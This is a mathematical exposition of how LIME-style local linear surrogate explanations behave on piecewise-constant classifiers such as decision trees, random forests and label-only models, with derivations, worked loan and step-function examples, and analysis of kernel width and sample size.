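# Local linear surrogate explanations of piecewise-constant classifiers

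## Piecewise-constant classifiers and the local linear explanation

A local surrogate explanation is a simple model that approximates a complicated one near a single input. Suppose a lender's classifier has scored a loan application and the applicant wants to know which features mattered. An analyst generates many variations of the application, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear model to the outputs, counting the closest variations most. The original application is called the explained point. The linear model's coefficients, one per feature, are called the weights, and the applicant receives them as the explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations).

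LIME works with any classifier, including many that a linear model seems poorly suited to describe. A linear model describes slopes, but decision trees, random forests and classifiers that return only a label have zero slope at almost every input. Their output stays exactly the same under small changes to the input and then jumps. LIME's explanations of these classifiers still usually have non-zero weights.

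### A tree with two features

Take a decision tree that predicts the probability of repayment from yearly income x₁ and existing debt x₂, both in thousands. The first split is at an income of 30. Applicants at or below it get a probability of 0.2. Above it, a second split at a debt of 10 separates applicants with a probability of 0.9 (debt of 10 or less) from applicants with 0.4 (debt over 10). In one line:

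f(x) = 0.2 · 1{x₁ ≤ 30} + 0.9 · 1{x₁ > 30, x₂ ≤ 10} + 0.4 · 1{x₁ > 30, x₂ > 10}

Each 1{…} is an indicator function, equal to 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 when it does not. Every applicant satisfies exactly one of the three conditions, so the sum picks out a single value. The general form is

f(x) = Σₖ cₖ · 1{x ∈ Rₖ}

with finitely many regions Rₖ that cover the input space without overlapping, and one fixed value cₖ on each. A classifier of this form is piecewise constant. The change in output at a border between two regions is a jump; at a debt of 10 the jump is from 0.9 to 0.4.

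The mathematical literature relies heavily on this way of writing a tree. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) starts with an attribution for a single indicator function and extends it to trees and random forests using only linearity, the rule that the explanation of a sum is the sum of the explanations. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, use the same approach to derive LIME's weights on a tree.

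### Why the gradient is no help

The gradient, the vector of partial derivatives of the output, is the obvious measure of a feature's local influence, but for this tree it is either zero or undefined. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 8 is well inside the 0.9 region. Moving either number by 1 does not change the output, so both partial derivatives are 0, and the same holds at every point in the interior of every region. At a debt of exactly 10 (with an income above 30), the derivative with respect to debt does not exist, because a step of size h into higher debt changes the output by −0.5, and the ratio −0.5/h grows without limit in magnitude as h shrinks.

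Both features affect this applicant's prediction, though. Three thousand more in debt would cut the predicted probability to 0.4, and an income of 30 would cut it to 0.2. The gradient is also the same for someone who barely clears both thresholds as for someone with an income of 300 and no debt.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on a random sample of other inputs, beyond what the prediction alone implies. For trees of depth 3, the gradient is zero with probability 1 over the choice of explained point. Learning that it is zero rules out every tree with a split exactly at that point. But for any finite sample of other inputs, some tree without such a split makes the same predictions as each excluded tree, so the zero gradient is not informative. Explanations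 built from gradients, such as SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, have the same problem.

### Which classifiers are piecewise constant

A single decision tree is piecewise constant at any depth. A leaf's predicted probability for a class is normally the share of the leaf's training examples that belong to that class. If the tree grows until every leaf contains only one class, all its probabilities are 0 or 1, and they carry no more information than the predicted label.

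A random forest averages the outputs of many trees. The average can only change where at least one tree's output changes, so it is constant on any set of inputs that share a leaf in every tree. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes an ensemble as one tree, possibly very large, whose leaves are the non-empty intersections of the individual trees' leaves. Most jumps between these leaves are small. In a forest of 500 trees, crossing a border that belongs to only one tree changes the average by at most 1/500, or 0.002. Borders that many trees share, as happens with yes/no features, can produce much bigger jumps. With so many small jumps, the average can look like a smooth slope at a coarse scale, but its gradient is as uninformative as a single tree's. *s-LIME* (2022), which proposes a modified version of LIME, calls gradients meaningless for random forests.

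Gradient-boosted trees add up leaf values instead of averaging them, and usually convert the total to a probability. Where the total is constant, so is the probability. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) uses the sum to compare two inputs. The difference between their totals comes entirely from the trees in which they land in different leaves.

Nearest-neighbour voting is also piecewise constant when the votes are equal. With four neighbours, the share for a class can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and it can change only where one training example replaces another among the nearest four. With Euclidean distance, the borders between regions can run at any angle, whereas those of a standard tree are always parallel to the axes. If the votes are weighted by distance, the share varies continuously and the classifier is no longer piecewise constant.

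In the last case, the output is piecewise constant because the system returns only a class label, regardless of how the model works inside. Consider a logistic regression with two features and coefficients 2 and −1. Its probability p has the gradient p(1 − p) · (2, −1), which is never zero. Suppose the system returns only "approve" when p is at least 0.5 and "refuse" otherwise. Coded as 1 and 0, this output is constant on each side of a straight line and jumps at the line. The output of a smooth neural network is also piecewise constant if its interface returns only the top class.

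The choice between labels and probabilities changes the function being explained, even when the model stays the same. Suppose a forest's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55 as debt rises. The probability drops by 0.4, but the label doesn't change. A further fall to 0.45 lowers the probability by only 0.1 but changes the label from 1 to 0. An explanation of the label can only pick up changes at the decision boundary, so it misses the first drop, which an explanation of the probability includes.

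### An early workaround

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed the gradient of the class probability as an explanation, and they had to deal with classifiers that offer no probability. Their answer was to build a smooth imitation from the classifier's own labels. The imitation, a Parzen window estimator, sets the probability of a class at x to a weighted share of the surrounding points:

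p̂(c | x) = Σ k(x − xᵢ) over the points that the classifier labels c, divided by Σ k(x − xᵢ) over all points

Here k is a bell-shaped function that gives nearby points more weight, and its width is a free parameter. Baehrens and colleagues choose the width at which the imitation's labels differ least often from the classifier's, and then differentiate the imitation. They apply this method to nearest-neighbour voting and to a support vector machine, using only the predicted labels.

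They acknowledge that the gradient gives no meaningful explanation where the class probability is flat. Widening the bell used for smoothing recovers coarse structure, but only for points that are not too far from a border. Any slope in the explanation depends on the width of the smoothing as well as on the classifier, and LIME has a version of the same dependence.

### The LIME recipe

LIME drops the idea of one smooth imitation for the whole input space and fits a fresh linear model for each explained point. The steps in the algorithm of Ribeiro and colleagues are:

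1. Draw N inputs z₁, …, z_N at random. The probability distribution they come from is the sampling distribution.
2. Run the classifier on each one and record the output f(zᵢ), which can be a probability or a 0/1 indicator for the class of interest.
3. Give each sample an importance πᵢ that falls with its distance D from the explained point x, using πᵢ = exp(−D(x, zᵢ)² / σ²). The number σ is the kernel width.
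4. Fit a linear model with at most K non-zero coefficients to the recorded outputs.
5. Report the coefficients.

In the plain numerical case, step 4 means choosing an intercept b and a vector of weights w that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ · (f(zᵢ) − b − w · zᵢ)²

This is weighted least squares. A miss on a sample close to x costs more than an equal miss on a distant one. Ribeiro and colleagues present it as a special case of a broader objective,

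ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

in which G is a family of simple models, L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω penalises complexity. For linear models they set the penalty to infinity as soon as g uses more than K features. Solving that exactly is intractable, so they first select K features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fit the weights of those K by least squares. With several classes, the procedure explains each class separately.

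The linear model can use different inputs from the classifier. For text, each of its features is 1 if a given word of the original document is kept and 0 if it is removed, and the classifier receives the document without the removed words. For tabular data, the standard software sorts the values of each numerical feature into bins by default.

According to its documentation, the LIME package for Python uses 5,000 samples by default and fits them with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The package requires a function that returns class probabilities, so anyone with a label-only model has to recode its labels as probabilities of 0 and 1. It sets the kernel width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features and measures distances on standardised data. In the chapter *LIME* of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, Christoph Molnar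 asks where the 0.75 comes from and has no answer.

The 2016 kernel formula divides the squared distance by the squared width, while Garreau and von Luxburg follow the default software and divide by twice the squared width. At a distance of one kernel width, a sample therefore has an importance of about 0.37 under the 2016 formula and 0.61 under theirs. Kernel widths from papers that use different conventions are not directly comparable.

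### Measuring the fit

Along with the weights, the package returns an R-squared, the usual measure of fidelity, meaning how closely the surrogate reproduces the classifier's outputs on a stated set of inputs:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² / Σᵢ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − f̄)²

where g is the surrogate and f̄ the weighted average of the classifier's outputs. A value of 1 means the surrogate matches every sample that counts, and 0 means it does no better than the constant f̄.

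A high score is weaker evidence than it looks. The documentation of ELI5, another Python library for explanations, warns that a high score can arise because the generated data are too easy and uniform, or because the area around the explained point is too small to be interesting. In the extreme case for a piecewise-constant classifier, every sample lands in the same region. A flat surrogate then reproduces the outputs perfectly, every weight is zero, and R² is 0/0, which is undefined. Molnar's chapter gives a similar example, a deep decision tree that filters spam comments. For the harmless comment "PSY is a good guy", LIME gives every word a weight of zero because the predicted class stays the same whichever word is missing.

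### Two separate controls on "local"

LIME has two easily confused settings that determine what counts as near the explained point. The sampling distribution sets where the samples come from, and the kernel width sets how fast their weight falls with distance. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that the distribution of the perturbed inputs determines which neighbourhood is local. The kernel width then narrows that neighbourhood or leaves it wide.

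For tabular data, the LIME software by default centres its samples on the mean of the training data, although many readers of the 2016 paper would assume that the samples surround the explained point. An option in the source file *lime tabular* centres the samples of continuous features on the explained point instead, without changing the kernel width. Molnar calls the default problematic but notes that samples spread over the whole data set are more likely to include some with a different prediction, which gives LIME something to learn from. This is important for a piecewise-constant classifier. According to its R Project documentation, the iml package for R has a version of LIME that uses the original data instead of artificial samples and measures closeness with Gower distance, a similarity score for mixed data types that needs no kernel width.

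Kernel weighting cannot substitute for sampling near the explained point, because it can only discount samples that already exist. If the explained point is an unusual applicant far from the average, and the samples cluster around the average, then a narrow kernel makes the fit depend on only a handful of samples. The surrogate's coefficients may then change substantially when the analyst repeats the procedure with a new random seed. Stability refers to how little the coefficients change between such runs.

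Two questions remain. The first is why the surrogate's weights are non-zero when the classifier's gradient is zero at almost every sample, and what they measure if not a slope of the classifier. The second is how much that quantity reflects the classifier rather than the sampling distribution and kernel width, which the analyst or a software default sets.

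## Theory: why a linear fit to samples gives non-zero weights

Least squares fits a line to the classifier's outputs at many inputs, without using its slope at any of them. If some samples land across a border, their outputs differ from the rest and the fitted weights are usually non-zero. The mathematics is simplest for C-LIME (continuous LIME), a simplified version of LIME that Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) describe in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. It leaves numerical features as they are instead of sorting them into bins, draws samples from a normal distribution centred on the explained point x, counts every sample equally instead of using a kernel, and doesn't penalise large weights. Leaving out the kernel loses little generality, because a Gaussian kernel centred on x times a normal density centred on x is proportional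 to a narrower normal density. The kernel therefore has the same effect as drawing the samples from closer to x.

### The weights as a covariance

With unlimited samples, the fit chooses the intercept b and the weights w that minimise

E[(f(z) − b − w · z)²]

where z is a random sample and E is the average over the sampling distribution. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[f(z)] − w · x, because the samples average to x. Substituting this and setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives C w = Cov(z, f(z)), and therefore

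w = C⁻¹ Cov(z, f(z))

Here C is the covariance matrix of the samples, and Cov(z, f(z)) is the vector of covariances between each feature and the output. If the features are sampled independently, each with standard deviation s, the weight of feature j is Cov(zⱼ, f(z)) / s².

The only derivatives in this argument are with respect to b and w. The argument uses only the classifier's outputs, so the classifier can have any number of jumps.

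Since the samples are centred on x, subtracting the constant f(x) from every output leaves the weights unchanged:

wⱼ = E[(f(z) − f(x)) · (zⱼ − xⱼ)] / s²

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, uses this subtraction to make estimates less noisy. For a piecewise-constant classifier, the subtraction also makes samples in the same region as x contribute exactly zero, so the whole weight comes from samples in other regions. For example, the loan applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 8 has a predicted probability of repayment of 0.9. If s is 5, a sample with the same income and a debt of 9 is in the same region and contributes nothing. One with a debt of 12 has a predicted probability of 0.4 and contributes −0.5 · 4 / 25 = −0.08 to the average for debt.

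The ridge penalty λ in the standard software doesn't change this. Agarwal and colleagues show that the penalty replaces C in the formula with C + λI, where I is the identity matrix. For independent features with equal variance s², this multiplies every weight by s² / (s² + λ).

### The gradient of a blurred classifier

The covariance formula has a second reading. Define the blurred classifier F as the average output over samples around x:

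F(x) = E[f(z)] = ∫ f(u) p(u − x) du

where p is the normal density with mean zero and covariance C. The explained point x appears only inside p, which is smooth. To find the gradient of F, one can therefore differentiate p and leave f alone. For a normal density, the gradient of p(u − x) with respect to x is C⁻¹(u − x) p(u − x), so

∇F(x) = C⁻¹ E[f(z)(z − x)] = C⁻¹ Cov(z, f(z))

This equals w, so the weights are the exact gradient of F, the local average of the classifier f, at the explained point, rather than the gradient of f itself.

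Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2024) prove the general version of this result in *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation*, to train models through non-differentiable steps such as sorting. They also allow other sampling distributions, provided the density has no jumps. However, the gradient matches the least-squares weights only for the normal distribution. With Laplace-distributed samples, for instance, the gradient of the blurred function uses only the sign of each sample's displacement from x, while least squares also uses its size. The covariance formula still gives the fitted weights in that case, but they are no longer the gradient of the average over the same samples.

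### A single step

Suppose there is one feature and the output rises from 0 to 1 at a threshold a distance D from x. The blurred output is the probability that a sample lands above the threshold, which is Φ(−D/s) if the threshold is above x, with Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Its derivative with respect to x is

w = (1/s) · φ(D/s)

where φ is the standard normal density. The weight is the height of the sampling density at the border. With s = 1, it is 0.399 if x is at the border, 0.242 at a distance of 1, 0.054 at a distance of 2 and 0.004 at a distance of 3. A jump of size J multiplies these numbers by J.

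A single weight therefore combines the size of a jump with its distance from the explained point x. A jump of 1 at a distance of 2 gives the same weight, 0.054, as a jump of 0.135 at x. The weight also depends on s, and it goes to zero as s shrinks unless x is exactly on the border.

The line explains a share of the variance equal to φ(D/s)² / (Φ(D/s) · (1 − Φ(D/s))). This share peaks at 2/π, or about 0.64, when x is on the border, and falls to 0.44 when x is one standard deviation away. A correct linear fit to a single step therefore has an R-squared well below 1.

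### Several jumps

Covariance is linear in the output, so the weights of a sum of functions are the sum of their weights. With jumps J₁, J₂, … at distances D₁, D₂, … along one feature,

w = Σₖ Jₖ · (1/s) · φ(Dₖ/s)

A forest's weights are the average of its trees' weights, and small jumps in the same direction add up. If a forest's output rises by 0.002 every 0.02 units, its overall slope is 0.1, and the formula gives very nearly 0.1 as long as s is much larger than 0.02 and the steps continue well past the samples. The weight is then close to what most users would take it to be.

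Jumps in opposite directions cancel. If the output is 1 within a distance of 1 on either side of x and 0 elsewhere, the two borders contribute 0.242 and −0.242 at s = 1, so the weight is zero, as it would be for a feature that the classifier ignores. Baehrens and colleagues describe the same problem for their gradient explanations, using three clusters in a horizontal row with the middle one in a different class. At the centre of the middle cluster, the gradient is zero although the horizontal position decides the class. They suggest using second derivatives there, which show that the horizontal position matters but cannot give a direction, since moving either way changes the class.

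### Borders in several dimensions

With more features, a border is a line or a surface, and the sum over jumps becomes an integral:

w = ∫ J(u) · n(u) · p(u − x) dS(u)

The integral runs over all border points u. Here n(u) is a unit vector perpendicular to the border at u, and J(u) is the change in output when crossing the border in that direction. We derive the formula by writing the gradient of F region by region and applying the divergence theorem, which turns the integral of a gradient over a region into an integral over its boundary. Every border then appears twice, once for each region it separates, and the difference between the two regions' outputs is the jump J(u).

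Each piece of border in a standard tree is perpendicular to one feature's axis, so it contributes only to that feature's weight. If the features vary independently in the samples, this contribution is the product of the jump in the tree's output, the sampling density of that feature at the threshold, and the probability that the other features are in the range where the threshold applies.

Take a classifier that returns 1 when x₁ exceeds 1 and x₂ exceeds 0, and returns 0 otherwise. At the explained point (0, 0.5), with s = 1, the weights are

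w₁ = φ(1) · Φ(0.5) = 0.242 · 0.691 ≈ 0.167

w₂ = φ(0.5) · Φ(−1) = 0.352 · 0.159 ≈ 0.056

The point is nearer to the threshold on x₂ than to the threshold on x₁, but the weight for x₂ is only a third as large as the one for x₁. The threshold on x₂ affects the output only where x₁ exceeds 1, and only 16% of the samples fall there. From this point, changing x₂ alone cannot change the output, because x₁ is too low. The x₂ weight of 0.056 therefore comes entirely from samples in which x₁ has also changed, which makes it easy to misread. The linear fit explains about 32% of the variance.

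For the loan applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 8, and s = 5 for both features, the same calculation gives weights of −0.036 per thousand of debt and 0.0057 per thousand of income. The debt weight is larger in magnitude because the applicant is 2 from the debt threshold and 10 from the income threshold. These weights give poor predictions for this applicant. With another three thousand of debt, the surrogate's output falls by 0.108, while the tree's falls by 0.5. At the applicant's own position, the surrogate returns 0.716, the average over the samples, while the tree returns 0.9.

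A sloping border spreads its contribution over several features. Consider the logistic regression with coefficients 2 and −1 that returns only "approve" or "refuse". Its one border is a straight line perpendicular to (2, −1), so the weights are

w = (1/s) · φ(D/s) · (2, −1) / √5

with D the shortest distance to the line. At D = s = 1 this is (0.216, −0.108). The surrogate recovers the ratio of the two coefficients from the labels alone, but their size is lost: a model with coefficients 20 and −10 and the same border would get the same weights.

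### An equivalence theorem and its limit

SmoothGrad, an explanation method for neural networks, averages the model's gradient over noisy copies of the input, so its expected output is E[∇f(z)]. The main theorem of Agarwal and colleagues is that if SmoothGrad and C-LIME use the same normal distribution, they have the same expected output, C⁻¹ Cov(z, f(z)). They state it for any function f.

A step function is a counterexample to the equivalence of SmoothGrad and C-LIME. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the border, where a sample lands with probability zero. SmoothGrad therefore returns 0, while C-LIME returns (1/s) · φ(D/s).

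The half of the proof about C-LIME is the least-squares derivation above, and it holds for steps. The other half relies on Stein's lemma, an identity for normal distributions:

Cov(z, f(z)) = C · E[∇f(z)]

The appendix states that the lemma holds if the partial derivatives exist almost everywhere and their average magnitude is finite. A step satisfies both conditions, since its derivative is 0 everywhere except at one point. But with D = s = 1, the left side is 0.242 and the right side is 0. The missing condition is absolute continuity, which means integrating the derivative recovers the changes in the function. A function with a kink meets this condition, but a step does not, because its derivative integrates to 0 while the function rises by 1. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* uses the step as its example of how the identity fails.

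The theorem holds for the models in the paper's experiments. Agarwal and colleagues trained small neural networks with a smooth activation function on one synthetic data set and two real ones, about company bankruptcies and online shopping. The two explanations were practically the same with about 100 or more samples. These networks have no jumps, so the experiments could not have exposed the gap.

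Their robustness theorem has the same limitation. It bounds how fast either explanation can change as the explained point moves, and the bound is proportional to the model's largest gradient. A step's gradient is 0 wherever it exists, so the bound would make the C-LIME weight the same at every point, but the weight changes at a rate of up to 0.242/s². Their bound on the number of samples C-LIME needs requires only that the outputs lie between −1 and 1, so it still holds for models with jumps.

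The equivalence holds mathematically if we use a more general kind of derivative. *Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points* (2020) proves a version of Stein's lemma for this derivative, under which the derivative of a step is a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike at the border with an area of 1. The average of the spike over the sampling distribution is the sampling density at the border, which is exactly the C-LIME weight. Software can't compute that average by sampling gradients, though, because no sample ever lands on the border.

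### Averaging gradients across a jump

Researchers in robotics have studied this failure closely because a simulated robot's motion can change abruptly when it touches something. In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) compare two ways of estimating the gradient of a blurred function: averaging gradients, as SmoothGrad does, and averaging outputs multiplied by the noise that produced them, which amounts to the covariance formula. They prove that the estimate from outputs is correct on average even when the function has jumps, whereas their proof for averaged gradients requires a continuous function. In their step example, every sampled gradient is zero, so the estimates have zero variance. A user who checked stability by repeating SmoothGrad on a random forest would get identical results every time, even though every weight was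 zero.

A very steep slope causes much the same trouble as a jump. Putting a ramp of width 0.001 in place of the step, at a distance of 1 with s = 1, makes the function continuous, so the equivalence theorem applies and the expected gradient is 0.242. But the gradient is 1,000 on the ramp and 0 elsewhere, and a sample has about a 0.02% chance of landing on the ramp. In roughly 98% of runs with 100 samples, none lands there and the average gradient is 0. If one does, the average is 10. An average of outputs times noise over the same 100 samples has a standard error of about 0.06. Suh and colleagues use the term "empirical bias" for this pattern, in which the estimator is right on average but nearly every run gives a wrong answer with a deceptively small spread.

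*Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for discontinuities. If a function is smooth, large differences between its outputs must come with noticeable differences between its gradients. When the gradients vary too little for the observed spread of outputs, the method discards them and uses only the outputs. Samples from both sides of a piecewise-constant classifier's border are the extreme case, because their outputs differ while their gradients are all zero.

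Another fix is to keep the gradients and add the missing border integral. *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* (2018) does this to derive an unbiased estimator for functions that are smooth within each of finitely many regions. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) notes that an earlier correction that adds boundary terms is efficient only when linear conditions define the regions. A tree's splits are linear conditions, but the method needs their locations. A surrogate fit captures the border integral from the classifier's outputs alone, so it works for a classifier that the analyst can only query.

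### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, another standard explanation, compares the explained point x with a reference input x′, the baseline. It moves along the straight line between them, integrates each partial derivative and multiplies by the change in the feature:

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The method's appeal is that these scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). As *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) explains, this follows from the fundamental theorem of line integrals, which covers continuous, piecewise-differentiable models, but a tree is not continuous. Suppose the applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 8, and the baseline has an income of 20, a debt of 15 and a predicted probability of 0.2. The scores should add up to 0.7, but both are 0 because the partial derivatives are zero along the line between the two, except at the two points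 where it crosses a border.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) helps explain why SmoothGrad and integrated gradients both fail. It treats many explanation methods as fitting a simple model near x, where the methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure fit. According to *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey that restates the framework, both methods fit the simple model whose gradient best matches the classifier's. A flat surrogate matches a zero gradient perfectly, so changing the neighbourhood doesn't help. C-LIME matches outputs instead, so a flat surrogate is not the best fit when the outputs covary with a feature.

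*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019) extends the method to trees by replacing each jump with a series of ever steeper continuous functions and taking the limit. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) explains that when the line crosses a border that belongs to one feature, that feature gets the entire jump. In the loan example, the line first crosses the income threshold, at a debt of 11.5, and the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4. It then crosses the debt threshold, and the probability rises to 0.9. Income therefore gets 0.2 and debt gets 0.5, for a total of 0.7. Unlike with the surrogate's weights, a jump contributes in full to these scores however far it is from the applicant, but only jumps on the line between the applicant and the chosen baseline contribute.

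### Smoothing before differentiating

The gradient of the smooth imitation that Baehrens and colleagues built from labels turns out to be a covariance as well. Let hᵢ be 1 if the classifier gives the point xᵢ a different label from x, and 0 if the label is the same. If each point counts in proportion to the bell-shaped function k(x − xᵢ), their explanation simplifies to

Cov(xᵢ, hᵢ) / σ²

where σ is the width of the bell and the covariance uses the same proportions. A weighted least-squares fit would divide by the covariance matrix of the weighted points instead of by σ². When the points are dense and evenly spread, the two are nearly equal and the explanations agree. They come apart in gaps and at the edges of the data.

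In their nearest-neighbour test, Baehrens and colleagues used a classifier to separate the iris species versicolor from setosa and virginica. Petal length and width mattered most, but their signs were opposite for setosa and virginica. A setosa flower would need larger petals to be classified as versicolor, while a virginica flower would need smaller ones. Setosa and virginica belong to the same class in this task, so a single set of weights for the whole class would have hidden this difference.

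In their test on a support vector machine, the bell width that best reproduced the labels gave zero vectors in the interior of each class. A larger width made those explanations point towards the other class, but widening the bell further left only two directions, and some explanations pointed the wrong way.

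## Theory: how the neighbourhood's size and shape change the weights

*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) proves that the slopes of a least-squares fit depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the underlying function is nonlinear. The surrogate of a truly linear classifier would therefore have the same weights whatever samples the analyst drew. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) calls it perilous to ignore the input distribution when the linear model is wrong. In most statistical work that distribution comes with the data, but in LIME the analyst or a software default chooses it. Because a step function is highly nonlinear, this choice affects the surrogate's weights.

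### One border at five neighbourhood sizes

For a single step from 0 to 1 at a distance D, normal samples with a standard deviation of s give a weight of (1/s) · φ(D/s). With the border at D = 1:

| s | Weight | Share of samples across the border | R² | Standard error of the weight, 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.000007 | 0.00003% | 0.000008 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.108 | 2.3% | 0.13 | 0.009 |
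| 1 | 0.242 | 16% | 0.44 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.176 | 31% | 0.58 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 42% | 0.63 | 0.0009 |

The weight peaks exactly at s = D. Its logarithm is −ln s − D²/(2s²) plus a constant, and the derivative with respect to s is

−1/s + D²/s³

which is positive for s below D and negative for s above it. The height of the peak is 0.242/D. Below the peak, few samples reach the border. Above it, plenty do, but the line has to spread the same rise of 1 over a wider range, so the weight falls roughly as 0.4/s.

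Since every border has its own peak, the ranking of the features can also change with s. Suppose one feature has a jump of 0.3 at a distance of 1 and another has a jump of 0.6 at a distance of 2. The first feature gets the larger weight when s is below about 1.47, and the second does when s is above that. Neither ranking is a mistake, because the weights depend mostly on distance in a small neighbourhood and mostly on the size of the jump in a large one.

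To use the table with real software, one has to work out s from two settings. If the samples have a standard deviation of τ around x and the kernel width is σ in the software's convention, multiplying the two bell curves gives

1/s² = 1/τ² + 1/σ²

With binning off, samples centred on x and features standardised (τ = 1), the default kernel width gives s = 0.83 for four features and 0.96 for twenty. The default kernel therefore barely narrows the neighbourhood, and its size depends almost entirely on the spread of the samples.

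### The sign can change

Now let the output rise by 1 at a distance of 1 and fall by 3 at a distance of 2, on the same side of x. The weight is

w = (1/s) · [φ(1/s) − 3φ(2/s)]

The weight is positive when exp(3/(2s²)) is greater than 3, or when s is below √(3/(2 ln 3)), which is about 1.17. It is 0.107 at s = 0.5, 0.080 at s = 1, −0.187 at s = 2 and −0.143 at s = 5.

A probability cannot fall by 3, but the crossover depends only on the ratio of the jumps, so the weight changes sign at the same s when the probability rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and then falls to 0. For this classifier, a small increase in the feature raises the probability and a large one reduces it to 0, and a single slope cannot show both effects. With two jumps on one side of x, the weight changes sign only if the farther jump is larger and in the opposite direction. A farther jump of equal or smaller size can shrink the weight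 but never reverse it.

Garreau and von Luxburg also find sign changes in the default, binned version of LIME, and call them worrying because a user would read the same feature as helpful at one kernel width and harmful at another. Their earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), shows that some kernel widths can reduce a feature's weight to zero. In a practical example from *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) halved the kernel width for a random forest on credit data, and 20% of the weights changed sign.

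### A forest's staircase

Many small jumps in the same direction behave much better. Take a regular staircase with steps of height h and width L, so that its overall slope is h/L. Adding up one bell curve per border gives a sum that repeats every L units, and its Fourier series is

w = (h/L) · [1 + 2e^(−2π²s²/L²) · cos(2πa/L) + …]

where a is the distance from x to the nearest border and the omitted terms are smaller still. The second term is a ripple around the overall slope. At s = L/4 the ripple is 58%, so the weight is about 1.6 times the slope for a point on a border and 0.43 times the slope for a point in the middle of a step. At s = L/2 it is only 1.4%. At s = L it is below one part in a hundred million.

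An s of half a step's width is therefore enough, which is 0.01 for a forest that rises by 0.002 every 0.02 units. A forest is flat beyond the range of its training data, so the staircase has a finite length. If it extends a distance A on either side of x, a large s reduces the weight to the slope times the share of samples that land on the staircase. That share is 95% at s = A/2 and 68% at s = A. With fifty steps on each side (A = 1), any s between 0.01 and 0.5 gives a weight within about 5% of the overall slope.

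A single large step has no such plateau, so an analyst can test for one by doubling s a few times. A weight that stays steady probably reflects something like a slope, while one that keeps changing comes from a few large jumps. Real forests have irregular steps, so the lower end of the plateau will be less sharply defined than in this calculation.

### Too few samples across the border

All these weights are calculated for unlimited samples. With 5,000 samples and a border at D/s = 3, the expected number of samples across the border is 5,000 · Φ(−3), or about 7. At D/s = 4 it is 0.16, so about 85% of runs have no sample across the border and return a weight of exactly zero. Most of the other runs have one sample across it and return a weight about six times too large. The average over many runs is right, although hardly any single run is close to it.

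Classifiers normally return the same output each time for the same input, so it may seem odd that the weights vary between runs. Buja and colleagues explain why they do. When a straight line cannot match the function, its slope depends on which inputs happen to be in the sample, even if the outputs contain no noise. Write η(z) for the gap between the classifier and the best line at z. For independent features with equal spread, their general formula reduces to a standard error of approximately

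SE(wⱼ) = (1/s²) · √( E[η(z)² · (zⱼ − xⱼ)²] / N )

Replacing the expectation with an average over the residuals gives the sandwich estimator. An analyst can compute it from a single run and report it beside each weight. It is unreliable when few samples cross a decision boundary, and it is zero when none do.

For a single step, the standard error relative to the weight depends only on D/s and N. Reducing it to 10% takes about 210 samples at D/s = 1, 3,400 at 2, 72,000 at 3 and 3.2 million at 4. The default of 5,000 samples is therefore enough for borders within two standard deviations, but far too few for those beyond three.

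The weights of features that the classifier ignores are noisy too. With the border at D/s = 1, s = 1 and 5,000 samples, the weight of an independent, unused feature varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.0039. A feature with a border of the same size at a distance of 3 has a weight of 0.0044, so a single run isn't enough to distinguish it from an unused feature.

*OptiLIME* (2020), which proposes a way to choose the kernel width, argues that wider kernels give more stable weights because the standard deviation of a regression slope falls as the inputs spread out. In the table, this holds from s = 0.5 upwards. At smaller sizes the absolute standard error falls again, to 0.0013 at s = 0.25 and 0.0002 at s = 0.2, because most runs return zero. Relative to the weight, however, it rises sharply, to 250% at s = 0.25. Explanations at these sizes would therefore get a high stability score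 if the score were based on absolute spread.

Agarwal and colleagues prove a guarantee for a finite number of samples. For a classifier with outputs between −1 and 1 and d features, the fitted weights are within ε of their limit with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ C · d · ln(d/δ) / min(εs², εs³/‖x‖, ‖x‖, 1/s²)²

where ‖x‖ is the distance of the explained point from the origin and C is a constant that they leave unspecified. The bound grows when s is very small or very large. It also goes to infinity as x approaches the origin, which must be a by-product of the proof, since moving the origin doesn't change the slopes of a fit with an intercept.

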